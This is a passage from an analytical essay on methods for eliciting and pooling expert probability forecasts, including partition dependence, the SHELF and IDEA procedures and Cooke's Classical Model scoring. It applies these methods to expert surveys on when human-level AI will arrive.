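| Later or never | 10% | – | 11.3% | – |

She believes the probability of arrival within ten years is 10%, but she states almost 16%. The median moves from 2057 to 2054, and the peak moves from the 2047–2066 bin to the 2042–2046 bin. Short bins near the present add probability to the near future because each attracts as much as a bin four times as long.

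A different layout can create a dip. Suppose the interviewer offers 2027–2031, 2032–2046, 2047–2051, 2052–2066, 2067–2086 and "later or never". If her belief gives every year in 2047–2066 the same probability, it still has a single peak. But her stated probabilities for the first three bins come to 1.56%, 1.45% and 2.47% per year, which fail the single-peak test only because a long bin sits between two short ones.

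An interviewer can also raise the stated chance that transformative AI arrives very late or never by splitting the last bin, "later or never", into "later" and "never". If the respondent believes each has a 5% chance, her stated total for the two rises from 11.3% to 14.5%.

Fixed-year questions may have the same problem in another form. "Will it arrive by 2040?" has two possible answers, so the equal split is 50%. In experiments Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, people's answers leaned towards one half when the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and towards one seventh when it was whether the hottest day would be Sunday. With a w of 0.3, a belief of 10% by some early date would become 22% and a belief of 90% by a late date would become 78%, making the cumulative curve too flat at both ends.

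*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's work, supports partition dependence but finds it more dependent on context than expected. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the effect persists even when people give a lower and an upper probability for each event. Because the strength of the effect varies with the situation, an analyst can't apply one standard correction to every forecast.

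Asking the same forecaster twice gives an estimate of w. Suppose the bin for 2027–2036 appears once in a list of four and once in a list of 12, and she gives it 20% and 15%. Equal shares would be 25% and 8.3%. Her answers differ by 5 points and the equal shares by 16.7, so if w is the same both times, it is 5 divided by 16.7, or 0.3, and her underlying belief is about 18%. When answers are rounded to the nearest 5%, this estimate is very rough for one person, but an average over a large group would be more reliable. A simpler precaution is to choose bins that the forecaster considers about equally likely, because a pull towards equal probabilities would then barely change her answers.

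### Letting experts rate their own range

In the four-step question, experts give, in order, the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between those limits. In a three-point question, they also give the two limits and a best guess, but the probability is fixed in advance, for example at 80%.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on specialists making predictions in their own fields. Two groups of public health experts, with 21 and 24 members, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. They were overconfident by 12 percentage points, much less than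 in earlier research.

The second and third studies suggested that four steps work better than three. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

To compare experts who chose different confidence levels, an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. Mandel and colleagues use a rule that stretches both sides of the range in proportion. If B is the best guess, L the lower limit, U the upper limit, C the expert's confidence and S the target, the new limits are

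B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

A forecaster who gives a range of 2030 to 2051, a best guess of 2036 and 60% confidence would get an 80% range of 2028 to 2056. This rule assumes that probability grows in proportion to distance from the best guess, as it would if the probability per year were constant on each side. The rule stretches the range by a third to go from 60% to 80%, but a normal distribution requires stretching it by about half, so the rule gives ranges that are too narrow for bell-shaped beliefs. It can also give dates that have already passed, such as a lower limit of 2025 if the forecaster had 50% confidence and the target were 90%. Fitting a curve that starts today avoids both problems.

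The four-step question asks for the limits first to prevent anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three online experiments with questions whose answers were percentages. Asking for the limits first did not significantly change the width of the ranges or their hit rates, which were between 62% and 67% for ranges rescaled to 80%. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant difference in the accuracy of the best guess.

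Still, people who gave the limits first had the smaller average error in all nine comparisons. In each experiment, their overall error was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower, where errors were about 21 points. That is consistent with a small benefit, and asking in this order takes no extra work. One weakness is that the researchers could use the answers of only 550 of the 1,312 people who completed the surveys.

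### Two complete procedures

Two widely used procedures build these questions into a meeting of experts. One is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Before either procedure starts, the organisers choose the experts, train them and give them a file of the relevant evidence. In SHELF, the facilitator then leads these steps:

1. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values.
2. She gives her median.
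3. She splits the values on each side of the median into two equally likely parts, which gives her quartiles.
4. The facilitator fits a curve and shows it to her, along with some probabilities it implies.
5. She revises her answers until she accepts the curve.
6. The experts compare their curves, discuss the reasons for the differences and agree on one distribution for the group.

Wilson and colleagues explain that the agreed curve represents a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person whose beliefs the group tries to describe. The curve need not match any expert's own view.

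The other procedure is IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question and privately answers the four-step question.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The analyst averages the second answers, often giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

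IDEA should make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, because participants give their second estimates privately and don't have to accept a common distribution. SHELF has the advantage of producing a distribution that the whole group has examined and agreed on. Wilson and colleagues note that groups seeking consensus usually need days to produce distributions for several quantities.

Showing the expert the fitted curve is the most important step for AI forecasts, because it reveals what their answers imply about other years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a median wait of 15 years, quartiles of 8 and 28 years, and a longest plausible wait of 60 years. A lognormal with a median of 15 and a σ of 0.93 fits the median and quartiles almost perfectly. It gives a 4% chance of arrival within three years and an almost 7% chance of a wait longer than 60 years. The facilitator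 can then ask whether she accepts that second probability, given that she called a wait that long implausible.

If she doesn't, he can offer a Weibull curve with k = 1.25 and λ = 21 years. It comes within two percentage points of all three stated probabilities and puts only 2.4% of the probability beyond 60 years. If she prefers the lognormal after seeing both, her highest plausible date was too early. The analyst learns about the tail from this comparison without asking her for a 99% date.

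The evidence for this step is mostly practical. Falconer and colleagues say that instant visual feedback helps, but they cite reviews of elicitation practice to support this. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, use the same loop in their method. None of the format experiments tested the group discussion or compared forecasters who saw their fitted curve with others who did not. Hu and Simmons's results give a reason for caution, since a person who looks at a smooth curve centred on her own guess may become more confident in it. The facilitator should therefore ask about specific implications of the curve, and not only whether it looks right.

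### Central dates or extreme dates

The SHELF method uses quartiles, while AI surveys have asked for 10% and 90% dates. Alhussain and Oakley point out that calibration tends to get worse as analysts ask for more extreme quantiles. This is a reason to ask for quantiles nearer the middle, and other statisticians have suggested tertiles, which divide the distribution into three equally likely parts. But Alhussain and Oakley generally prefer questions that experts are comfortable answering, and in their experience experts may find moderate quantiles harder to judge. In their example, they asked for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

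The evidence on calibration in this trade-off comes from experiments, while the claim that moderate quantiles are difficult to judge comes from the two statisticians' experience. Budescu and Du (2007), cited by Mandel and colleagues, found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 50% ranges were too wide, and 70% ranges, which run from the 15% to the 85% quantile, were about right. A curve based only on quartiles may therefore be too wide, and one based only on 5% and 95% dates may be too narrow.

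Overconfidence in the tails changes the dates substantially. Take a lognormal forecast with a 10% date 5 years away, a median of 15 years and a 90% date 45 years away. If the range from 5 to 45 years deserves only 68% confidence, like the 80% ranges of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' experts, σ must rise by about 29%. The 10% date then moves to 3.7 years and the 90% date to about 62 years. A planner who needs to be ready before the chance of arrival reaches 10% loses about a quarter of the available time.

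A reasonable compromise is to ask the forecaster for the median and roughly the 15% and 85% quantiles, fit a curve to them, and then check its early tail by asking how likely transformative AI is to arrive by a specific year the planner cares about. If the answer doesn't match the curve, the forecaster needs to reconsider one of the two.

### Applying the results to a one-off event

These experiments mostly concern next month's weather, football scores, survey percentages and historical dates, because researchers can check the answers. Few of the studies used experts, and none covered an event decades away that might never happen. Even in the election experiment, participants had a lot of help, because they knew that every president on the list had been elected between 1900 and 1999. Someone forecasting transformative AI has no such upper limit, and their last bin has to hold both very late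 arrivals and the chance that it never arrives.

There is some reason to expect overconfidence to be at least as bad in forecasts about AI. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, distinguish uncertainty caused by variation in the world from uncertainty caused by ignorance. The commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia is uncertain both because commutes vary and because most people don't know exactly how much they vary or what a typical one is.

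In three experiments, people spread probability over bins for quantities of this kind. Their distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, but needed to be wider to be well calibrated, because people could also be wrong about the typical value. The participants were aware that their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to allow for it in their answers.

There are no past arrivals of transformative AI to show how much the wait usually varies, so most of the uncertainty about its date comes from ignorance. If forecasters underestimate this kind of uncertainty, their curves will be too narrow, though nobody has shown that they underestimate it as much as people in experiments do. An interviewer can ask a forecaster how likely it is that her main argument for her median date is wrong, and which dates she would give if it were. Her answers supply the weights and dates for a mixture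 of scenarios.

Analysts sometimes adjust an expert's answers using her record on similar questions, but this can't help much with transformative AI. Falconer and colleagues point out that such adjustment is impossible when there are no past estimates to learn from. They also discuss security failures, where each site is unique and experience from other sites may be only vaguely relevant. Forecasters who compare transformative AI to electricity or the steam engine have much the same problem.

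The findings about consistency transfer more easily than those about hit rates, because testing them doesn't require knowing when transformative AI will arrive. A researcher could randomly assign half of a group of AI forecasters to five-year bins and half to ten-year bins, then compare the two average curves. Any large difference would have to come from the bin width.

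## What calibrated expert panels show

Most of the experiments on question formats used volunteers. The largest record of professionals' ranges comes from the Classical Model, a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s for scoring and combining expert judgements. The analyst asks experts calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. The analyst scores each expert's ranges on these questions, then gives the better experts more weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

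*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses of the method for nuclear safety, ice sheet research and the long eruption on Montserrat. In a study of food-borne illness, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

### How the scores work

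Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, and in some studies also 25% and 75% quantiles. Three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her 5% quantiles, 45% between those and her medians, 45% between her medians and her 95% quantiles, and 5% above her 95% quantiles.

Statistical accuracy measures how closely the actual shares match these. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to Cooke and colleagues' paper, gives the formula. For N questions, with a share sᵢ of the true values in interval i and an expected share pᵢ, the mismatch is

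2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The mismatch statistic is zero for a perfect match. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance.

Take an invented expert who answers 20 questions. The expected counts in the four intervals are 1, 9, 9 and 1, but hers are 3, 7, 6 and 4, so seven true values lie outside her 90% ranges. Her mismatch is

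2 × [3 ln(3/1) + 7 ln(7/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] = 9.3

and the p-value is 0.026. Only about one calibrated expert in 40 would do this badly. The table compares her with other invented experts.

| Expert's ranges | Counts in the four intervals | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as expected | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1 |
| A little too narrow | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
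| Too wide | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Much too narrow | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 65% | 0.026 |
| Right width, but medians mostly too high | 1, 16, 2, 1 | 90% | 0.006 |

The last expert has the worst score despite a perfect hit rate, because the true value was below her median 17 times out of 20. An AI forecaster with the same fault would give good ranges but set most of her median dates too late.

Small differences between scores mean little. Calibrated experts' scores are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and one in 20 will score below 0.05 by chance. Most studies use about ten questions, which Cooke says is enough to detect only gross differences. When he compares studies with different numbers of questions, he calculates every score as if each study had the smaller number. Scored on ten questions, the expert with the 65% hit rate would have a mismatch of 4.65 and a score of 0.20.

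An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, or how concentrated her distributions are. The analyst joins her quantiles with straight lines and compares the result with a uniform distribution over the range of the whole panel's answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If qᵢ is the share of this whole range that lies in interval i, the score for one question is

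Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 40 and 70 have an informativeness score of 0.39. Moving the outer two halfway towards the median, to 30 and 55, raises the score to 0.97. The expert's overall informativeness is her average score over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her informativeness. Suppose the expert with the 80% hit rate has an average informativeness of 0.39, and the one with the 65% hit rate has 0.97. Multiplying each by the expert's accuracy score gives 0.24 and 0.025, so the weights are 91% and 9%. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands, while informativeness usually differs by a factor of less than three.

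The analyst also sets a minimum accuracy score, below which an expert gets no weight, and then takes the weighted average of the experts' curves to get the pooled distribution. The minimum can be a fixed level, such as 5%, or whichever level gives the pooled distribution the best combined score. The second option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

### Honesty and quality

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. According to the theory behind the model, when there is a minimum accuracy score, honesty gives an expert the best expected score only over a long series of questions.

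Other scoring rules do encourage honesty on every question. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that these rules can rank experts badly. In their example, two weather forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts, using probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. For one forecaster, rain comes exactly as often as stated. For the other, it comes on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the rest. The Brier score, a common rule based on squared errors, rates the calibrated forecaster worse, at 0.34 against 0.18 (lower is better).

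The example is less damning than Nane and Cooke suggest. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and her forecasts would be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But a planner with a single probability for a single event can't benefit from that skill and needs the probability to be well calibrated, so a score based on calibration is more relevant for AI dates.

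### How often the experts were wrong

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave 6,864 sets of quantiles. Only 27% of the experts scored above 5% on accuracy. Most of the failures came from overconfidence, with far too many true values in the tails of the experts' distributions.

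Nane and Cooke publish the details of a 2018 panel on ice sheets, in which 20 experts each gave 90% ranges for 16 calibration questions. If the experts had been calibrated, about 32 of the 320 ranges would have missed the true value. Between 128 and 147 did, depending on how one counts values almost exactly on a limit, so the miss rate was at least 40% instead of 10%.

This is no worse than what other researchers have found. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. Correcting an error of that size in a bell-shaped forecast would require multiplying the standard deviation by about 2.4. In their experiment, IT professionals and students were about equally overconfident. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth, so they must also have been narrower to miss about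 as often.

An analyst can't correct for overconfidence by widening every expert's range by a standard amount, though. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) examined about 5,000 ranges stated at 90% confidence in earlier Classical Model studies and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Cooke wrote in an article for *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so reputation isn't a reliable way to pick out good forecasters either.

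Most panels contain one or two experts with acceptable accuracy scores. The best score in a panel is generally at least 10,000 times the worst, and this gap is the main argument for weighting experts by performance.

### Performance weights on new questions

Performance weights look very good on the questions used to set them. In 53 of the 58 studies in Cooke's update, they gave a better combined score than equal weights. A fair test needs other questions, but the quantities the panels were set up to forecast usually stay unknown for years. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest.

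Clemen removed one question at a time, used the remaining questions to set the experts' weights, and predicted the answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions of 13 larger studies into halves and used each half to set the weights for predicting the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this result arising by chance at 0.0012, but the two comparisons from each study used the same experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

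Cooke also argued that Clemen's procedure is biased. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the bias using a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they deserve equal weights. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The pooled forecast then gives tails a probability of only 32%, and the analyst tests that forecast on the missing tail. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head.

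The bias in this example depends on the tosses splitting evenly. Over all the sequences a coin could produce, the removed toss is independent of the others, so on average the procedure gives a fair estimate of the probability assigned to the next toss. Later tests that hold back several questions at once are a more convincing answer to Clemen.

| Researchers | Studies | Method | Performance weights better |
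|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | Remove one question at a time | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | Set weights on 80% of questions, test on 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including those 33 | Same | 42 |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result like 42 out of 49 would have a probability of about one in five million. Performance weights had better combined scores because their distributions were more concentrated. Colson and Cooke found them about twice as informative as equal weights, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. But performance weights were less accurate on new questions, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 across the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

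The test may also favour narrow ranges, because informativeness scores rise whenever ranges shrink, and there are often too few test questions to show that the ranges are too narrow. With ten calibration questions, only two remain for testing, and two can seldom reveal the problem. Colson and Cooke reply that the loss of statistical power affects both kinds of weights equally, and that accuracy scores on two questions can still differ by a factor of 31. Even so, a planner who mainly fears being surprised has a reasonable case for equal weights, while one who needs a narrower range to act on has a good case for performance weights.

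Expert weights based on 10 or 16 questions can be very unstable. When Cooke and colleagues repeatedly recalculated the ice-sheet panel's weights using 13 of its 16 questions, eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

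Bolger and Rowe published another critical evaluation of the model in 2015. Cooke (2015) objected in his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that they had not used any of the public data on how experts perform.

### Skill, luck and shared mistakes

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, question by question, so that each imaginary expert had a mix of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and recalculated the scores.

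If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should be above 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the studies, but this happened in 20. The lowest scores were the hardest to reproduce by shuffling, so the evidence is strongest that some experts are consistently bad. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

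The test rules out luck that varies from one question to the next, but not a cause that lasts a whole session. An expert who was tired all afternoon would also look consistently bad, though she might do well another day.

Consistent differences between experts can also be small compared with differences between questions. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with calibration questions may have limited benefits. Nane and Cooke also found less variation between experts than between questions when they looked at where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. On the ice-sheet panel, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

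So the experts tended to make the same mistakes. On one of the 16 questions, the true value was at or above the 95% quantile given by 18 of the 20 experts. Weighting the experts differently could not have helped much, because almost none of them had a good answer. The date of transformative AI is a single question, and forecasters who read the same papers and talk to one another could all be wrong about it in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their forecasts independently.

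### Averaging curves instead of dates

The same data bear on whether to pool forecasts by averaging the experts' cumulative curves or their quantiles, a choice analysts face whether or not they weight experts by performance. Averaging quantiles is easier, especially with the metalog, but it can produce ranges that are much too narrow.

Suppose one forecaster's 90% range for transformative AI is 2028 to 2034 and another's is 2070 to 2090. Averaging the endpoints gives 2049 to 2062, which both forecasters consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps half of the probability near each forecaster's dates.

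In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, distributions made by averaging the experts' quantiles had accuracy scores below 5% in 18 studies, compared with only one for distributions made by averaging the experts' curves with equal weights. Averaged curves also gave better single estimates. Over 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians typically had an error 46% larger than the median of the averaged curve. On a question about ground beef, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged curve was close to the true value of 200.

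### When the result depends on the curve

The chi-square test uses only the experts' stated quantiles, so it treats a true value just above the 95% quantile the same as one far beyond it. Rongen and colleagues wanted to know whether more detailed tests would do better. These tests use the exact position of each true value in the expert's distribution, so they require a complete curve.

Rongen and colleagues tried two curves, the piecewise-uniform one, which joins the points with straight lines, and the metalog. They combined each with four tests:

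- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the actual spread of positions and an even spread.
- The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps.
- The Anderson–Darling test does the same but counts gaps in the tails more heavily.
- A version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives the best results when true values lie close to the medians.

| Test | Experts above 5%, straight lines | Experts above 5%, metalog |
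|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 27% | 27% |
| CRPS version | 32% | 18% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% |

Both columns use the same expert answers, but changing the curve cuts the share of experts who pass the Anderson–Darling test by almost two thirds.

The difference comes mainly from the tails. Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 20, 50 and 80, and the true value is 110. If the whole panel's answers run from 10 to 210, the 10% margin extends the straight-line curve to 230. The expert's last 5% is then spread evenly between 80 and 230, which puts the true value at her 96% quantile. The metalog depends only on her own three answers and puts the true value at her 99.7% quantile. The Anderson–Darling test gives a discrepancy at the 99.7% quantile about 14 times as much weight as one at the 96% quantile.

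This expert never said how her last 5% was spread, so neither curve is right about her. With straight lines, an overconfident expert benefits from colleagues who gave wider ranges, while with the metalog she is scored on a tail that comes from a formula. Scoring an AI forecaster on a curve that an analyst fitted to a few of her numbers has the same problem, because the score depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

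Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping the chi-square test as the default, partly because it doesn't require fitting a curve. They advise against the CRPS version, which gives the highest scores to experts whose ranges are too wide. Performance weights were more accurate than equal weights on every other test, although this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

### Answers that no metalog fits

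Many of the experts' answers were also too lopsided for an unbounded three-term metalog, which can't fit 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles when the gap on one side of the median is more than about seven times the gap on the other. In these cases, Rongen and colleagues had to add an upper or lower bound to the curve.

Answers with five quantiles were even harder to fit because many had no valid five-term metalog. Rongen and colleagues split those answers at the median and fitted a separate three-term metalog to each half. The resulting curve has a sudden step at the median, which defeats the purpose of choosing a smooth formula.

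They recommend straight lines as the standard choice for the Classical Model because the method works with any set of answers. They accept the metalog when an analyst needs a smooth curve for a technical reason, such as to use certain random sampling methods.

### Can a curve supply a missing answer?

People often prefer a smooth curve because they think it better matches what the expert had in mind. If they are right, an analyst could ask for three quantiles and use the curve to estimate the others. Rongen and colleagues tested this on the studies in which experts had given five quantiles. They removed the 25% and 75% answers, fitted both curves to the remaining three, and checked what probability each curve gave to the removed values.

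Neither curve predicted the missing answers well, and straight lines did better on average. The bell-shaped metalog generally put too much probability between the 25% and 75% quantiles, so the experts' distributions were flatter in the middle than the metalog.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within 2 years, 50% within 14 and 95% within 49. Joining these points with straight lines puts her 25% quantile about 7 years away, and so does fitting a metalog bounded at today. But her 75% quantile is 33 years away with straight lines and 24 years away with the metalog. Asking her for her 75% quantile could settle the difference.

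Rongen and colleagues also conclude that the best way to learn more about an expert's distribution is to ask for more quantiles. However, the additional answers hardly changed the results of performance weighting. Weights based on five quantiles improved the pooled distribution's accuracy score by an average of only 0.008, so the extra effort is worthwhile when someone needs the shape of the curve.

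Experts may also give some of the additional answers with little thought. In about 20% of cases, the expert's 25% quantile was exactly halfway between her 5% quantile and her median. Some experts may have believed this, but many were probably just picking the midpoint, which the analyst could have calculated without asking. A question about a particular year is harder to answer mechanically, so an interviewer could ask the forecaster above how likely transformative AI is to arrive within 25 years, and why.

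### One event and no close substitutes

The Classical Model needs many questions with checkable answers, and the arrival of transformative AI provides only one. For a single question, the accuracy formula gives a score of 0.66 if the true value falls inside the expert's 90% range and 0.11 if it falls outside. Both scores are above 0.05, so even a forecaster who was badly wrong would pass at the 5% level.

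The alternative is to test AI forecasters on other questions, but good ones are hard to find. Experts already know the dates of past breakthroughs. The analyst can soon check forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or chip spending, but these test knowledge of current trends. A forecaster could do very well on them and still have no idea whether current methods will lead to transformative AI. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for their own panels. Their cross-validation results might not extend to the questions that matter if something particular to the calibration questions causes the differences between experts.

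Calibration questions about AI would still help identify people whose ranges are far too narrow, since the shuffling test gave its clearest results for the worst experts. If a forecaster's 90% ranges for next year's results miss half the time, there is good reason to distrust her range for an event decades away. Good performance on these questions is less informative, because next year's results are easier to forecast than an event decades away.

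Cooke and colleagues also advise against trying to measure uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. They want such surveys "sharply distinguished" from studies in which an analyst trains, questions and tests each expert. The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is the kind they warn about.

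## The expert surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running large survey of when AI researchers expect human-level machines. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts doesn't give respondents the training or calibration tests that Cooke would want. But it asks random groups of researchers differently worded questions, which makes it possible to measure how much the wording changes the answers. It also publishes the individual answers, so other people can repeat the analysis with different curves.

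### From three points to one curve

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 wave, in which 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences replied. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and offered each $50. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

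A low response rate can bias the results if the people who reply hold different views from the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to reply as the average author, and that they expected HLMI sooner. A fully representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers by least squares, then averaged the curves to get the dates they published. The respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the fitted curves, so they could not object if a curve misrepresented their views. A SHELF meeting would have given them that chance.

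| Wave | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year. The 2047 date reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, but people kept using it long afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still gives it as a key finding of the expert surveys.

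AI Impacts has since released results from the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". Dates from that wave are comparable with 2047 only if the analysts fitted and pooled the answers in the same way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of these choices move the headline date by decades. AI Impacts planned to use his code, which lets an analyst switch between methods, for later waves.

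### The same belief as a year and as a probability

The effect of the question format is visible in the answers, before anyone fits a curve. The table gives the median answers from 2023, in years from the survey date.

| | Fixed-probability group | Fixed-year group |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 50 | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| FAOL | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70, 90% at 100 | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

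The fixed-probability group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the fixed-year group gave it only a 30% chance by then and reached 50% at 40 years. The fixed-year group also took twice as long to reach a 10% chance, at 10 years instead of 5. After fitting and pooling, Grace and colleagues got 50% dates of 17 years for the fixed-probability group and 34 years for the fixed-year group, so the gap did not come from the curve fitting.

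The gap for FAOL is also large. The fixed-year group gave it a 10% chance at 50 years, while a straight line between the other group's medians gives about 23%.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one format for the whole survey. Each group had hundreds of people, so chance differences in opinion can't plausibly explain a factor of two. The same researchers would have given different forecasts if they had been asked in the other format.

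For retail salespeople, this effect was large compared with ordinary disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski found that the median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace these workers by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probability group named an earlier year for the same probability.

Nobody has established why this happens. The pull towards equal probabilities that psychologists find in the laboratory doesn't explain much of it. Linear interpolation between the fixed-probability medians for HLMI gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40, while the fixed-year group gave 10% and 50%. A pull towards 50% could have lowered the 40-year answers, but it would have raised the 10-year answers, which are also lower.

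The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The fixed-probability answers alone put the 50% date at about 2040, and the fixed-year answers alone put it at about 2057. Using both formats is more honest than choosing one and hiding the difference, but the average doesn't measure a belief that is independent of the question format. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable".

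### Every task or every occupation

The choice between HLMI and FAOL matters even more. Among people who answered fixed-year questions, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In every wave up to 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

They say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined such a job may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who has considered "every task" in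 the abstract.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it and extending that rate of progress into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the HLMI question than to the 93 years from FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, and the hardest area would take longer than the median one.

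Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines them with equal weight, partly because of how people use the results. He checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

His evidence of selective citation is a good reason to put both dates in every summary, but a weaker reason to merge them. If respondents understood the questions differently, the merged curve doesn't forecast any particular event, and its 50% date depends on weighting the two questions equally. A table with separate rows for the two milestones and the two formats shows the disagreement clearly and takes up little space.

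### The point that the gamma misses

Adamczewski ranked the survey's gamma fits from best to worst to see how far they missed respondents' answers. The median fit was acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15%, the curve contradicted one of the respondent's answers outright.

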